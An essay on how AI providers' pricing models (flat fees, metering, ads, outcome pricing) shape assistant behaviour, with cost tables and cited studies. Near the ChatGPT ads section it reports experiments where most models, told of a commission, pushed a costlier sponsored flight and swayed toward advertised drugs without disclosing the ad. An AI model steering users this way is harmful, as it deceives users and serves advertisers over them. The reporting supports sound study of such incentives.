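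The price of processing text with AI has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024, according to Morningstar data in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If providers' costs fell nearly as fast, an ordinary chat is now cheap to serve. But sessions have grown. Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can use up to 1,000 times as many tokens as a standard prompt, according to TechSpot. A flat fee may therefore still deter a provider from encouraging people to delegate large jobs, while doing little to stop it from drawing out a late-night conversation.

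Now suppose a provider has many subscribers, nine in ten of whom have 30 sessions a month while the rest have 150. If everyone has one more session, the provider gains about $1.20 on each light user and loses about $1.20 on each heavy one. Its best policy is to encourage everybody to use the assistant more and to cap the heaviest users. Companies do roughly this. OpenAI's finance chief welcomes growth in messages, while paid plans have usage limits.

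The model doesn't explain why people who use an assistant more stay longer. Supporters are right that if the extra sessions are padding, they probably won't persuade anyone to renew, and a provider that pays for them is wasting its money. But some kinds of use keep customers longer than others. Suppose the caterer has 30 sessions a month for menus and emails, which makes her worth $85 to the provider. If she also hands over her bookkeeping, at an extra cost to the provider of $1 a month, the provider comes out ahead if she stays about ten days longer. With her records in the provider's system and her own skills fading, she might stay for years. So if she asks whether she should learn to keep her own accounts, the provider can still profit from the answer that brings it more work, even under a flat fee.

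### What heavy use costs a provider

In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was losing money on ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan, because people used it "much more than we expected". *Sam Altman says he's losing money on OpenAI's $200-per-month subscriptions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that he chose the price himself and expected it to make money. OpenAI had priced its basic plan almost as casually, choosing $20 after testing $20 and $42. The Pro plan had launched only late the previous year, with unlimited access to a model that OpenAI has long since replaced, so his remark is weak evidence about costs today.

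SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, has made more recent estimates. In 2026 it bought every paid plan from OpenAI and Anthropic and ran long coding tasks on each until it reached the weekly limit, according to Tom's Guide's *The math doesn't work*. It then calculated what the same tokens would have cost at list price, the metered rate the companies charge developers. A month's full use of the $200 plans would have cost about $8,000 for Claude and $14,000 for ChatGPT, far above the usual rule of thumb of $2,000. A later summary of the firm's work by Fireside Alpha (2026) puts OpenAI's figure at around $12,000.

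Such a customer costs OpenAI less than $14,000, because the list price includes a markup. SemiAnalysis assumed that list prices are four times the cost of generating the tokens, which would put the cost of full use at about $2,000 for Claude and $3,500 for ChatGPT. On that assumption, Anthropic breaks even on its $200 plan when a subscriber uses 10% of the allowance, and OpenAI breaks even on its own $200 plan at 5.7%. TechSpot gives higher break-even levels for the cheaper plans, about 20% for Claude Pro and the smaller Claude Max plan, and 11.4% for ChatGPT Plus and the smaller Pro plan.

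These results depend heavily on the assumed markup, which *AI's Affordability Crisis* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) calls implausible. The table shows how the break-even level on the $200 plans changes under different assumptions.

| Cost of serving, as a share of list price | Claude: cost of full use | Claude: break-even | ChatGPT: cost of full use | ChatGPT: break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no markup) | $8,000 | 2.5% | $14,000 | 1.4% |
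| 25% (SemiAnalysis) | $2,000 | 10% | $3,500 | 5.7% |
| 15% | $1,200 | 17% | $2,100 | 9.5% |

Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October, makes a large markup seem more plausible, at least for Anthropic. The company took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That left 85 cents of every dollar of revenue, compared with 12 cents a year earlier. The last row of the table is there because of this change.

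But this average covers all of Anthropic's customers, and subscriptions bring in a small enough share of its revenue that the flat plans could have much lower margins without changing the average much. The figure also leaves out the cost of developing models. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* calculates that counting half of research and development as a cost of serving customers would reduce the margin to about 55.5%. That matters a great deal to investors but less to the argument about flat fees, because one more message from the caterer does not add to the cost of developing the next model.

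How much a heavy subscriber costs the provider depends on whether it has spare computing capacity. Anthropic has consistently had more demand than it could serve, according to its prospectus. If a subscriber's overnight coding job takes up capacity that a metered customer would have bought, the provider loses that sale, so the job costs it close to list price. If the machines would otherwise have stood idle, the same job costs almost nothing, because Anthropic pays for most of its computing in advance. Providers have a strong reason to restrain heavy subscribers while capacity is short. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic has signed up for roughly $800 billion of further capacity, and if demand falls short of it, that reason could largely disappear.

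SemiAnalysis measured how much usage the plans allow, not how many subscribers use that much. Tom's Guide says that most of them come nowhere near the limits. The firm's lowest break-even level is 5.7% of the allowance on the $200 ChatGPT plan. That is about $800 of tokens a month at list price, and someone who mostly asks questions is unlikely to use that much. The losses probably come from a fairly small group of subscribers who, unlike the caterer, run agents for hours.

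### Less use is not always better for the user

Even when a flat fee gives the provider a reason to want less use, customers may not benefit. The fee is the same however much they use the service, so the provider profits most from people who pay and never use it.

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so each visit cost them more than $17, when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. Eighty per cent of them would have been better off paying by the visit. On average, they paid the club about $1,400 over their membership, about $600 more than they would have paid by the visit.

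Members who were asked how often they would go predicted 9.5 visits a month, more than twice the actual number. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract, which at $70 a month comes to about $160 in fees without a visit. People on the monthly contract paid extra to be able to cancel at any time, yet they were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than people who had committed to a year. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the best explanation is overconfidence, with people overestimating how much they will exercise and how likely they are to cancel. But they acknowledge that pressure from the clubs' sales staff could also account for most of the results.

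In the lifetime-profit model, if subscribers who never open the assistant forget to cancel and stay for 20 months instead of two, and nothing else changes, the most profitable number of sessions falls from 90 a month to zero. The provider then earns $400 from someone who gets nothing from the assistant, compared with $319 from a subscriber who has 90 sessions a month.

It is unclear how closely assistants resemble gyms. Using an assistant takes less effort than exercising, so people may be better at predicting whether they will do it, but a $20 charge is easier to overlook than a $70 one. OpenAI reports that people on individual plans send more messages after six months, which suggests that the typical subscriber is not idle, but an average can rise while a minority stop altogether. A provider could help that minority by writing to anyone who had not logged in for two months and offering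 to cancel, though a flat fee gives it a financial incentive not to.

#### Limits, cheaper models and shorter answers

Providers can also save money on people who do use the product, most visibly by limiting their use. In April 2026, the journalist Ed Zitron reported on leaked Microsoft documents about GitHub Copilot, the company's coding assistant. According to his report, which DSHR's Blog quotes, the weekly cost of running Copilot had nearly doubled since January, and Microsoft planned to pause new sign-ups for its student and individual paid plans, tighten its limits and eventually charge by the token. Anthropic has also added limits, which frustrated many of its customers, according to Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*.

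Anthropic also reportedly planned to include one of its most expensive models, Claude Fable 5, in its flat-fee plans only until 22 June 2026. After that, subscribers would have had to buy metered credits to use it unless the company found more capacity. Anthropic suspended the model days after launch for other reasons, so it is unclear whether it would have followed through.

These cases are evidence for part of the supporters' argument, since they show providers giving up use that costs too much. But a limit depends on how many tokens someone uses, not on what they are for. It might get someone to go to bed after six hours of talking to an assistant about a break-up, but it might also stop the caterer halfway through her tax return, on the weekend when she needs the assistant most.

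Subscribers can see a usage limit, but they may not notice if the provider starts sending their questions to a cheaper model. Tom's Guide expects providers to do this more often with easy requests. This can be harmless. According to TechSpot, The Wall Street Journal found that businesses could cut their costs by up to 95% by matching each task to a suitable model, and one start-up moved all of its traffic from Claude to a much cheaper Chinese model that it found comparable. But those businesses chose the cheaper model themselves and could test its work. If the caterer's provider chooses for her, she may get a slightly worse answer about sales tax and not know that a better one was available.

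A provider that charges a flat monthly fee can save money by making answers shorter. This gives it a reason to cut flattery, repetition and endless offers of further help, which most users would welcome. But it also gives the provider a reason to omit a caveat about a contract, or to skip the patient explanations a caterer would need to learn bookkeeping, since six evenings of tutoring take a lot of messages. Users can complain when an answer is too long, but it is hard for them to notice that something useful was left out.

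The fourth condition, that the commercial response has to reach the model's behaviour, faces a further difficulty. A provider can set separate usage limits for each plan. But if the same model serves free users, subscribers and businesses that pay by use, its habits, such as offering to take over a task, will reflect what suits the provider across all of them. A flat fee may therefore affect how much the caterer can use her assistant more than it affects the advice the assistant gives her.

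### Losing money to build habits

Critics object more broadly that a young company may not mind losing money on heavy users. Investors value it partly on how many people use its product and how often, and it may hope to charge users more once they depend on the product. DSHR's Blog compares this to a drug dealer giving away the first dose. Tom's Guide, which is friendlier to the industry, also says that cheap subscriptions build daily habits and win market share.

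Anthropic's prospectus describes another way subscribers are worth more than their fees. It calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who like Claude at home go on to recommend it at work, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. This rewards Anthropic for making a product that people want to recommend. It also means the company can gain from a subscriber who costs more than she pays.

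To add this to the lifetime-profit model, suppose each session brings the provider some later benefit worth s, such as a higher valuation or a better chance of a business contract. The cost per session is then effectively c − s. If c is 10 cents and s is 5 cents, the most profitable level of use rises from 90 sessions a month to 190. If s is 10 cents or more, profit has no peak, and the provider wants as much use as it can get.

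Every extra visit uses computing, so OpenAI's target for daily users suggests that it puts a high value on growth. Its investors were also prepared to fund large losses. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, including $5.73 billion for sales and marketing, according to figures from Zitron that DSHR's Blog quotes. Those costs cover the whole company, so they don't show how much of the loss came from heavy subscribers. They also don't show that OpenAI meant to make anyone dependent.

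The usual reply is that subsidies like this end, and some already have. Anthropic moved one small company from a subscription to token pricing in May 2026, and the company's chief executive told reporters, "Our spend went up 7x the first day". Forrester expects investors to stop tolerating the remaining subsidies once Anthropic goes public. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Rolfes predicts that the subscriptions themselves will disappear. Once people pay what their use costs, they have to reconsider whether it is worth the money, and many will cut back.

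The reply is weaker for someone who can no longer do without the product. If the price of the caterer's plan triples after two years, she may pay it because she has forgotten how to keep her own accounts, or never learned. The strategy that critics describe would start to become profitable when the subsidy ends.

Competition makes that strategy harder to carry out. The caterer may need an assistant, but not necessarily this one. A provider that spends years building her habit at a loss could see a rival collect the profit, unless her stored records or her familiarity with the product keep her from switching. Prices are also still falling. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut its prices to a fifth of their previous level in July 2026 and that Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. The habit-building strategy therefore depends more on how hard it is to switch than on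 dependence alone, and features that let people take their saved context to a rival weaken it considerably.

Ending the subsidies would also weaken the original argument. Providers can stop losing money on heavy users by charging them for what they use, but without a flat fee, providers no longer have a reason to want less use. Or they can wait for computing to get cheaper. SemiAnalysis thinks that models as good as Claude Opus 4.8 could eventually be profitable at around $20 a month. The flat fee would then survive, but heavy users would cost so little that providers would hardly need to discourage them.

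## Metered billing and advertising

If a provider charges for each use, or earns advertising money from it, the hour the caterer spends on her angry email brings in revenue. The provider then has less reason, and possibly none, to keep the conversation short.

### When each session earns money

Take the same illustrative subscriber as before. She pays $20 a month, costs the provider 10 cents a session, and stays for 2 + 0.1u months if she has u sessions a month. Now add a charge of 15 cents a session. The provider makes 5 cents on each one, so over the whole subscription it earns

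profit = (20 + 0.05u)(2 + 0.1u) = 40 + 2.1u + 0.005u²

Under the flat fee, profit peaked at 90 sessions a month. With metered billing, profit keeps rising with use as long as the charge for each session is higher than its cost, because every extra session earns a margin and also keeps her subscribed for longer.

In the formula, ads that bring in 15 cents a session yield the same profit as a 15-cent charge, but the user never gets a bill. OpenAI shows ads to people on its free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users* reports that early buyers were quoted about $60 per 1,000 views, or 6 cents a view. The table uses that price and keeps the other invented numbers.

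| Total profit from one user | 30 sessions a month | 90 sessions | 150 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 fee only | $85 | $121 | $85 |
| $20 fee plus 15 cents a session | $108 | $270 | $468 |
| $8 fee, one ad a session | $34 | $48 | $34 |
| $8 fee, three ads a session | $52 | $167 | $340 |
| Free, one ad a session | −$6 | −$40 | −$102 |
| Free, three ads a session | $12 | $79 | $204 |

With one ad per session, ad revenue doesn't cover the cost of computing, so a free user who comes more often adds to the provider's losses. Until ads cover that cost, the provider gains more by earning more from each session than by adding sessions. Three ads per session are enough to make additional use profitable, and the provider then wants as much use as it can get.

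The metered row overstates the provider's earnings because it assumes that customers ignore the price. The bill for 90 sessions a month would be $33.50, and some people would cut back. If a subscriber went from 90 sessions to 30, the provider would earn $108 from her, less than the $121 it made from the flat fee.

Metering and advertising also reward different kinds of use. A provider that charges by usage earns more when the caterer hands over her receipts, since an agent can use many tokens working through them overnight. But she sees no ads while she is asleep, and Jeff Hancock of Stanford University argues in Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) that advertising is a poor match for assistants that work in the background. A provider that depends on ads benefits more when she is using the chat herself, especially if she is about to buy something.

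### The move away from flat fees in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting customers use its flat-fee subscriptions with outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, a popular open-source program that can run agents around the clock. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* reports that customers could still use Claude in these tools but had to pay by use, at developers' rates or through a pay-as-you-go add-on. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools." GitHub Copilot moved to usage-based billing in June.

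Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* describes the new terms Anthropic announced for business customers in May. Businesses had paid $40 a month for a standard user and $200 for a premium one, typically with 10% to 15% off developers' rates. They now pay $10 a month for each nontechnical user and $20 for each user of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, plus a charge for tokens without the discount. Some automated work draws on separate monthly credits, which expire if unused. Forrester's clients objected that tighter limits and charges based on use made Claude Code much less valuable to developers. Forrester warns that a few heavy users can now run up a disproportionate share of the bill.

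Individual subscribers mostly kept their flat fees. In June, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month and allowed up to 1,280 messages a day before a downgrade, according to Michigan Public. OpenAI still offered Plus and Pro as subscriptions in late October, and Anthropic's April change kept subscriptions for people using its own apps. Metering has therefore spread furthest in agents and business software, where people hand over whole tasks. Someone who asks an assistant about an email probably still pays a fixed price or nothing.

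### What a visible bill does

Defenders of metering argue that a visible bill makes people ask whether each use is worth its price. Under a flat fee, another session costs the caterer nothing extra, so she may start one that is worth only a cent to her. A 15-cent charge gives her a reason to skip it, which also avoids waste because the session costs the provider 10 cents in computing.

Metering also helps people who would otherwise pay for something they don't use, like the gym members in DellaVigna and Malmendier's study. Someone who stops using a purely metered assistant stops paying for it, even if she forgets to cancel. The provider loses revenue as soon as she cuts back, so the third condition, that profit responds to what users do, holds better than under a flat fee.

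But the bill shows only part of what matters to the user. Suppose the caterer's bookkeeping uses $1 of computing a month, and the provider charges her $1.50 for what would be two hours' work. Six evenings of tutoring might cost her a few dollars. At these prices, money hardly matters. Her time and whether she needs to understand her own figures matter more, and neither appears on the bill. A visible bill is more useful to a company whose agents have just spent $40,000.

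Even at companies, the price of each task may not discourage use, because the employee who starts a task usually isn't the person who pays for it. Forrester says the usage forecast is now the most important number in a contract, because it determines how much the customer commits to spend. A company that commits to too much has in effect already paid for additional tasks, which gives staff a reason to use them. Credits that expire at the end of the month have a similar effect. The provider benefits if the forecast is too high, so Forrester tells buyers to challenge it.

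### Who counts the tokens

Metered assistants have the same problem as taxis that charge by distance, where the driver chooses the route. The caterer chooses the task, but the provider's model determines how many tokens it takes. An agent might read each receipt once or three times, then write her a single line of explanation or a full page. The extra reading may catch errors, but she cannot tell from the total whether it was worth paying for. Many models also reason at length before they answer, and providers often charge for this reasoning without showing all of it.

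In 2025, Ander Artola Velasco and co-authors studied a cruder problem, in which a provider bills for more tokens than its model used. This is possible because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. If a model produces "invoice" as one token, a dishonest provider could report it as two, "in" and "voice", and the customer would see the same word.

Making the provider disclose its tokens helps only partly. Velasco and co-authors proved that it is computationally hard to find the most profitable false split that still looks like something the model could have written, but a provider doesn't need the most profitable one. The researchers designed a quick method that splits some tokens further and checks whether the result is still plausible. In experiments with open models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families, a provider using this method could overcharge users significantly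 without raising suspicion, and the extra revenue exceeded the cost of running it.

They concluded that providers should charge by the character, since splitting a word into more tokens does not add characters. Members of the same group later developed a statistical test that lets an outside auditor detect false token counts by querying a provider repeatedly. These studies show that overcharging is possible and would be profitable, but not that any company does it.

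Deliberate overcharging would also be a serious risk for a large provider, because one employee or auditor could expose it. Longer answers are a more realistic concern, because they are legal and need no planning. If users like thorough answers and each extra paragraph brings in revenue, the provider has little commercial reason to train its model to be brief. Charging by the character would not change that. The caterer does her accounts only once a month and has nothing to compare the cost with, but a business that runs the same task thousands of times can compare what it costs with different providers, or may be able to pay per completed result instead.

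### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads on 9 February 2026 with logged-in American adults. By 21 October it had extended them to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Its Plus, Pro, business and education plans carry no ads.

The ads appear below ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI is also testing them during image generation. OpenAI's user guide, *Ads in ChatGPT*, says the company does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors, or near conversations about health or politics. Free users can turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages and tools.

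Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* explains how OpenAI chooses which ads to show in ChatGPT. A model detects signs in the conversation that the user may want to buy something and uses them to write search queries. If someone plans a trip to Yosemite and later asks about a shoe brand, the query might be for hiking shoes. The system finds and scores matching ads, then holds an auction among the highest-scoring ones. If no ad fits, it shows none. Advertisers pay per view or per click, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

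OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers and that advertisers cannot see users' conversations. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) also says that the company does not optimise for time spent and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

A provider could keep the promise about time and still earn more from return visits, or from having its assistant mention bookkeeping software whenever the caterer asks about her accounts.

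The ads have also changed since February. They first appeared in a shaded box with the word "sponsored" at the top, but by October the box was gone and the label had moved to one side, according to AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats*. According to AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*, advertisers can now target particular people by email address or phone number, and in September OpenAI introduced sponsored agents, which chat with users who click on an ad and draw on information the brand has chosen. None of this breaks the promise about answers, but users have to look harder to see what is an ad.

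#### Independent tests

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published an audit of ChatGPT's ads in August. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that they used 91 simulated accounts to hold more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads. They found that ads were clearly separate from the answers, but that accounts representing people with lower incomes were more likely to get ads. The odds fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of household income. The researchers could not explain why, and the audit does not show that OpenAI deliberately targets poorer people.

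The simulated accounts got about one ad for every 35 conversations. At $60 per 1,000 views, that comes to about a sixth of a cent per conversation. Real users may see more or fewer ads, but advertising seems to cover little of the cost of serving free users. Kommersant's *ChatGPT не дружит с рекламной выручкой* puts that cost at about $5 a year per person and expected advertising revenue at about $1, citing OpenAI's data.

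Kommersant also reports a study by Christian Schulze and Maximilian Kaiser, who found that companies earned $0.52 in sales for each dollar they spent on ChatGPT ads, compared with $3.40 for Google search ads. Schulze and Kaiser suggest that OpenAI could earn more by working ads more closely into ChatGPT's answers, but that this could make users trust the company less. For now, OpenAI is therefore probably under more pressure to make each conversation more valuable to advertisers than to make conversations longer.

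In an experiment, Wu and co-authors asked 23 models to act as flight-booking assistants and told them that the company would earn a commission on one of two flights. Portfolio's *Megbízhatunk-e a chatbot ajánlásában, ha közben reklámbevételt termel?* (2026) reports that they phrased this as a suggestion, not an order. Most of the models still recommended the sponsored flight, which cost about twice as much. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found in tests of twelve models that users can protect themselves with a short request, such as asking for a table. However, users have to know that they need to do this.

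Another team tested 12 models on 33 medical scenarios, with and without a labelled drug ad placed just before the question. The models chose the advertised drug 48% of the time with the ad and 35% without it, according to HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026). Only 30% of their answers mentioned the ad as a reason. The ads did not lead the models to recommend treatments that lacked evidence, so a doctor might see nothing wrong with their answers.

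Neither experiment tested ChatGPT's ads as users see them. By default, ChatGPT cannot see the ads below its answers, so they cannot influence it in this way. The exception is a button that lets users share an ad with ChatGPT and ask about it. OpenAI says advertisers don't influence those answers, but the drug experiment suggests that an ad can influence a model just by being in its input.

An outside researcher could partly check OpenAI's promise by asking the same questions in free accounts with ads switched on and off. A difference in the answers would be a warning sign, but finding none would not prove that OpenAI had kept its promise, because the same model may serve both kinds of account. If OpenAI had trained that model to mention products more often, it would do so in both.

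### Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of ads

Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026. Its *Claude is a space to think* says that Claude will show no sponsored links and no unrequested product placements, and that advertisers will not influence its answers.

Anthropic argues that ads would often be out of place in an assistant because people tell it things they would not type into a search engine. It also argues that ads could change the advice. If a user says he can't sleep, ads give the assistant a reason to look for something to sell him as well as for the cause. Even ads kept apart from the answers, Anthropic says, would reward a company for increasing engagement, and companies tend to expand advertising once they depend on it. The changes to ChatGPT's ads since February are consistent with that last claim.

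The promise also suits Anthropic's business. Most of its revenue comes from customers who pay by use, so it gives up less by refusing ads than a company with hundreds of millions of free users would. Anthropic also promoted the difference in Super Bowl commercials that mocked the idea of ads in AI chats. AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* reports that downloads of Claude rose from about 63,000 a day in January to about 225,000 on its best day in mid-February. Commercials seen by so many people might have raised downloads whatever they said, but the episode suggests that a provider can profit from promising restraint.

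Anthropic overstates its case when it says Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer." The company has no advertisers to please, but a company that charges by the token still earns more when its customers use more tokens. Anthropic also says it will explain its reasons if it ever needs to revisit its approach, so its promise is revocable.

### When advertisers pay

Competition usually pushes companies to treat their customers better. But if advertisers pay, they are the customers, and competition can make things worse for users. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* makes this argument about online advertising in general. Companies that profile people closely can charge more for ads, and those that refuse fall behind. The article cites a finding by Britain's competition authority that publishers earn around 70% less without ads based on people's behaviour.

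Suppose two free assistants compete for the caterer. One records more about her and steers her towards purchases more often. It earns more, and its provider spends the extra money on a better model and higher usage limits. She notices the better model but not the steering, so she chooses that assistant. Its rival then has to copy it or lose users. This is the problem of a bias that every provider shares, except that here competition spreads the bias. The argument is weaker if she can see what is happening and objects to it, as some of the people who downloaded Claude in February may have done.

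Defenders of advertising reply that it gives people access to assistants they couldn't otherwise afford. Only about 3% of American households were paying for AI in February 2026, according to Bank of America data reported by Michigan Public. A caterer with no money to spare may be better off with a capable assistant and an occasional ad for accounting software than with a worse assistant or none. Free users also have some choice, since they can turn ads off, though they give up messages and tools if they do. If ads do appear more often for people with lower incomes, the people who gain most from free access also see the most ads.

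The other reply is that a provider that committed abuses would lose its users' trust, and with it the business. OpenAI's Samantha Jacobson told advertisers in October that the company would protect trust even at the expense of revenue. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* points to the history of Facebook and Google, which also began with reassuring promises. Altman's views have shifted. In October 2024 he said he hated ads and found the idea of combining them with AI "uniquely unsettling", but 16 months later his company was selling them. In November 2025, however, he said that letting advertisers pay for a better place in ChatGPT's recommendations would be "catastrophic".

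Trust probably does protect users against that kind of abuse. If ChatGPT started praising whichever accounting program paid the most, people would compare answers, post screenshots and cancel. Trust protects them much less against an assistant that recommends decent products a little too often. The caterer might buy a good accounting program and never learn that a free spreadsheet would have been enough.

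## Business customers who demand measurable value

A catering chain with 40 kitchens can judge an assistant's effect on profits much better than the caterer, who will never know whether her wedding menus would have made money if she had learned to keep her own accounts. The chain can give the assistant to 20 kitchen managers, leave the other 20 to cost their menus as before, and compare the profits. If it finds that a menu loses money despite the assistant's tidy figures, it can complain, renegotiate or buy from a rival.

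Business customers provide one of the better arguments that commercial incentives push AI assistants toward users' genuine interests. Companies can run trials, compare suppliers, track returns and cancel, and one company's decision can move thousands of users. If companies reward assistants that do some good, and providers sell the same models to everyone, private users could benefit from the companies' checks.

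### How much providers depend on businesses

Anthropic depends heavily on business customers. Customers who pay by use brought in roughly 83% of its revenue in 2025, according to its prospectus, which is better evidence than a press release because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors. This share is only a rough guide to business revenue, because individual developers also pay by use and some companies buy subscriptions for their staff. Customers who each spend at least $100,000 a year are almost certainly organisations, and together they brought in at least $1.19 billion in the year to September 2026.

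OpenAI probably earns a larger share of its revenue from individuals. If its roughly 100 million paying ChatGPT customers spend an average of $8 to $20 a month, they bring in about $10 billion to $24 billion of the company's roughly $50 billion in annual revenue. This estimate is crude, since employers may pay for some of those subscriptions and the company total comes from a newspaper report. But it suggests that OpenAI has to please individuals as well as companies.

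### From pilot to renewal

Suppose a restaurant chain wants an assistant to calculate the cost of its dishes and order supplies. It first records how long managers spend on this work and how much profit each kitchen makes. It then tests two assistants on the same 500 old orders, counts their mistakes, and lets 20 randomly chosen kitchens use the better one for three months. If those kitchens save time or earn more than the others, the chain signs a contract based on a forecast of how much its staff will use it.

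Some large companies do run trials like this. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company gave randomly chosen developers an early coding assistant. Developers who used it completed 26% more tasks, but even with 4,867 developers, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 6% to 46%. If the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a company that tested the same tool on 500 developers would have a margin of error of about 63 percentage points, too wide to distinguish a 26% gain from no gain.

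After the rollout, the chain can easily track how many managers open the assistant, how many tasks they give it and what it costs. None of this shows whether the kitchens are more profitable. When the contract comes up for renewal a year later, the chain would like to know what its kitchens would have earned without the assistant, but by then every kitchen has it, and food prices and bookings have changed too.

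Many buyers have less evidence than that. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about software engineering, reports that European companies tend to want clear value before they spend more on AI tools, while American companies are more comfortable investing first and measuring later. The caterer is also a business customer, but she has only one kitchen and no one to run a trial.

Even a careful buyer's tests mostly reward accuracy, as does competition for private users. The chain can count the mistakes in 500 old orders within a week, but it cannot as easily tell whether its managers should have kept doing the work themselves.

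### Paying per resolved query

A buyer can avoid some of this measurement by paying only for results. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges this way for Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions and can take actions such as issuing refunds. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom's head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, says the company considered charging per user or per use but decided against both because "the value comes from the outcome, not the activity."

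Outcome pricing removes one fault of metered billing, which is that the provider can charge more when its AI uses more tokens. If Fin needs twice as many tokens to answer a question, Intercom bears the extra cost. Intercom also loses revenue as soon as Fin stops getting results, so its profit depends on the customer's results, at least as far as the contract can define them.

Intercom counts a query as resolved in two cases. In a "confirmed" resolution, the customer says that Fin's last answer was satisfactory, for example by typing "Ok thanks". In an "assumed" resolution, the customer leaves without asking for more help. The query is still open if the customer asks a follow-up question or requests a person. Intercom charges only once per conversation, even if Fin answers several questions, and only if Fin has given an actual answer.

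But people also leave when they give up. Suppose a retailer has 1,000 conversations a month, pays $1 per resolution and spends $6 on each conversation its staff handle. The table shows what happens if the agent starts taking longer to tell customers they can speak to a person, so 100 more of them give up. All the numbers are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agent solves the problem | 500 | 500 |
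| Customer gives up and leaves | 200 | 300 |
| Customer asks for a person | 300 | 200 |
| Reported resolution rate | 70% | 80% |
| Retailer pays for the agent | $700 | $800 |
| Retailer pays its staff | $1,800 | $1,200 |
| Retailer's total cost | $2,500 | $2,000 |

The agent solves no more problems than before, but its seller earns $100 more and the retailer saves $500. Only the retailer's customers are worse off. The retailer has a financial reason to object only if each of the extra 100 people who gave up costs it more than $5 in lost business. Its monthly report would look excellent whether or not it was losing that much, but it could find out by counting how many people come back with the same problem, or by asking customers a week later.

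An agent could also raise the count with a confident wrong answer, since a customer will leave satisfied if she believes it. If she discovers the mistake and returns the next day, she starts a new conversation, which may lead to a second charge.

Fin also sorts sales prospects. Intercom charges the customer $9.99 for each prospect Fin marks as meeting the customer's criteria and $0.99 for each one it rejects, so Intercom would earn more if Fin were lenient. The customer can check for leniency fairly easily, because it writes the criteria and can see how many of the accepted prospects go on to buy.

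Intercom has since moved from charging for resolutions to a wider range of outcomes. Intercom says an outcome counts when Fin successfully completes an action that the buyer set it up to perform. According to an Intercom help page, this includes a procedure that the buyer has designed to end with a handoff to a person. Charging for a handoff can be fair, because an agent that collects an order number and a photograph of the damage saves staff time. But it also means the buyer can pay for an outcome before anyone has solved the customer's problem. The loose definition isn't evidence that Intercom abuses it, and buyers can set hard limits on what they spend.

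A provider could offer the caterer similar terms, perhaps $5 for each month of finished accounts. It would have a good reason to finish them quickly and correctly, but it would earn nothing by teaching her to do them herself. Outcome pricing rewards a provider for doing delegated work well, but it still rewards the provider for getting people to delegate the work.

### Whether buyers can measure the value

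Companies are using more AI without reporting more profit from it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people conducted for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, the share deploying agents at scale rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among smaller ones it stayed at 22%. Across all respondents, 37% credited AI with any contribution to operating profit, about the same as the year before.

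Even so, 60% expected their organisations to invest more in AI over the next year. If both questions went to the same people, at least 23% expected higher spending though they had not credited AI with any profit so far. But one in five respondents said that running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, and 32% said that their organisation had decided not to buy some software because it could build its own with coding agents. Businesses can clearly reject a supplier, but they may not know when they should.

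The survey records opinions rather than financial accounts, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. But 80% of respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive. Those gains may be real but not raise company profits, or they may be smaller than people think. Research on programmers gives some support to both explanations.

#### From code to products

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows how much each kind of output grew after developers adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work alone.

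| Output | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
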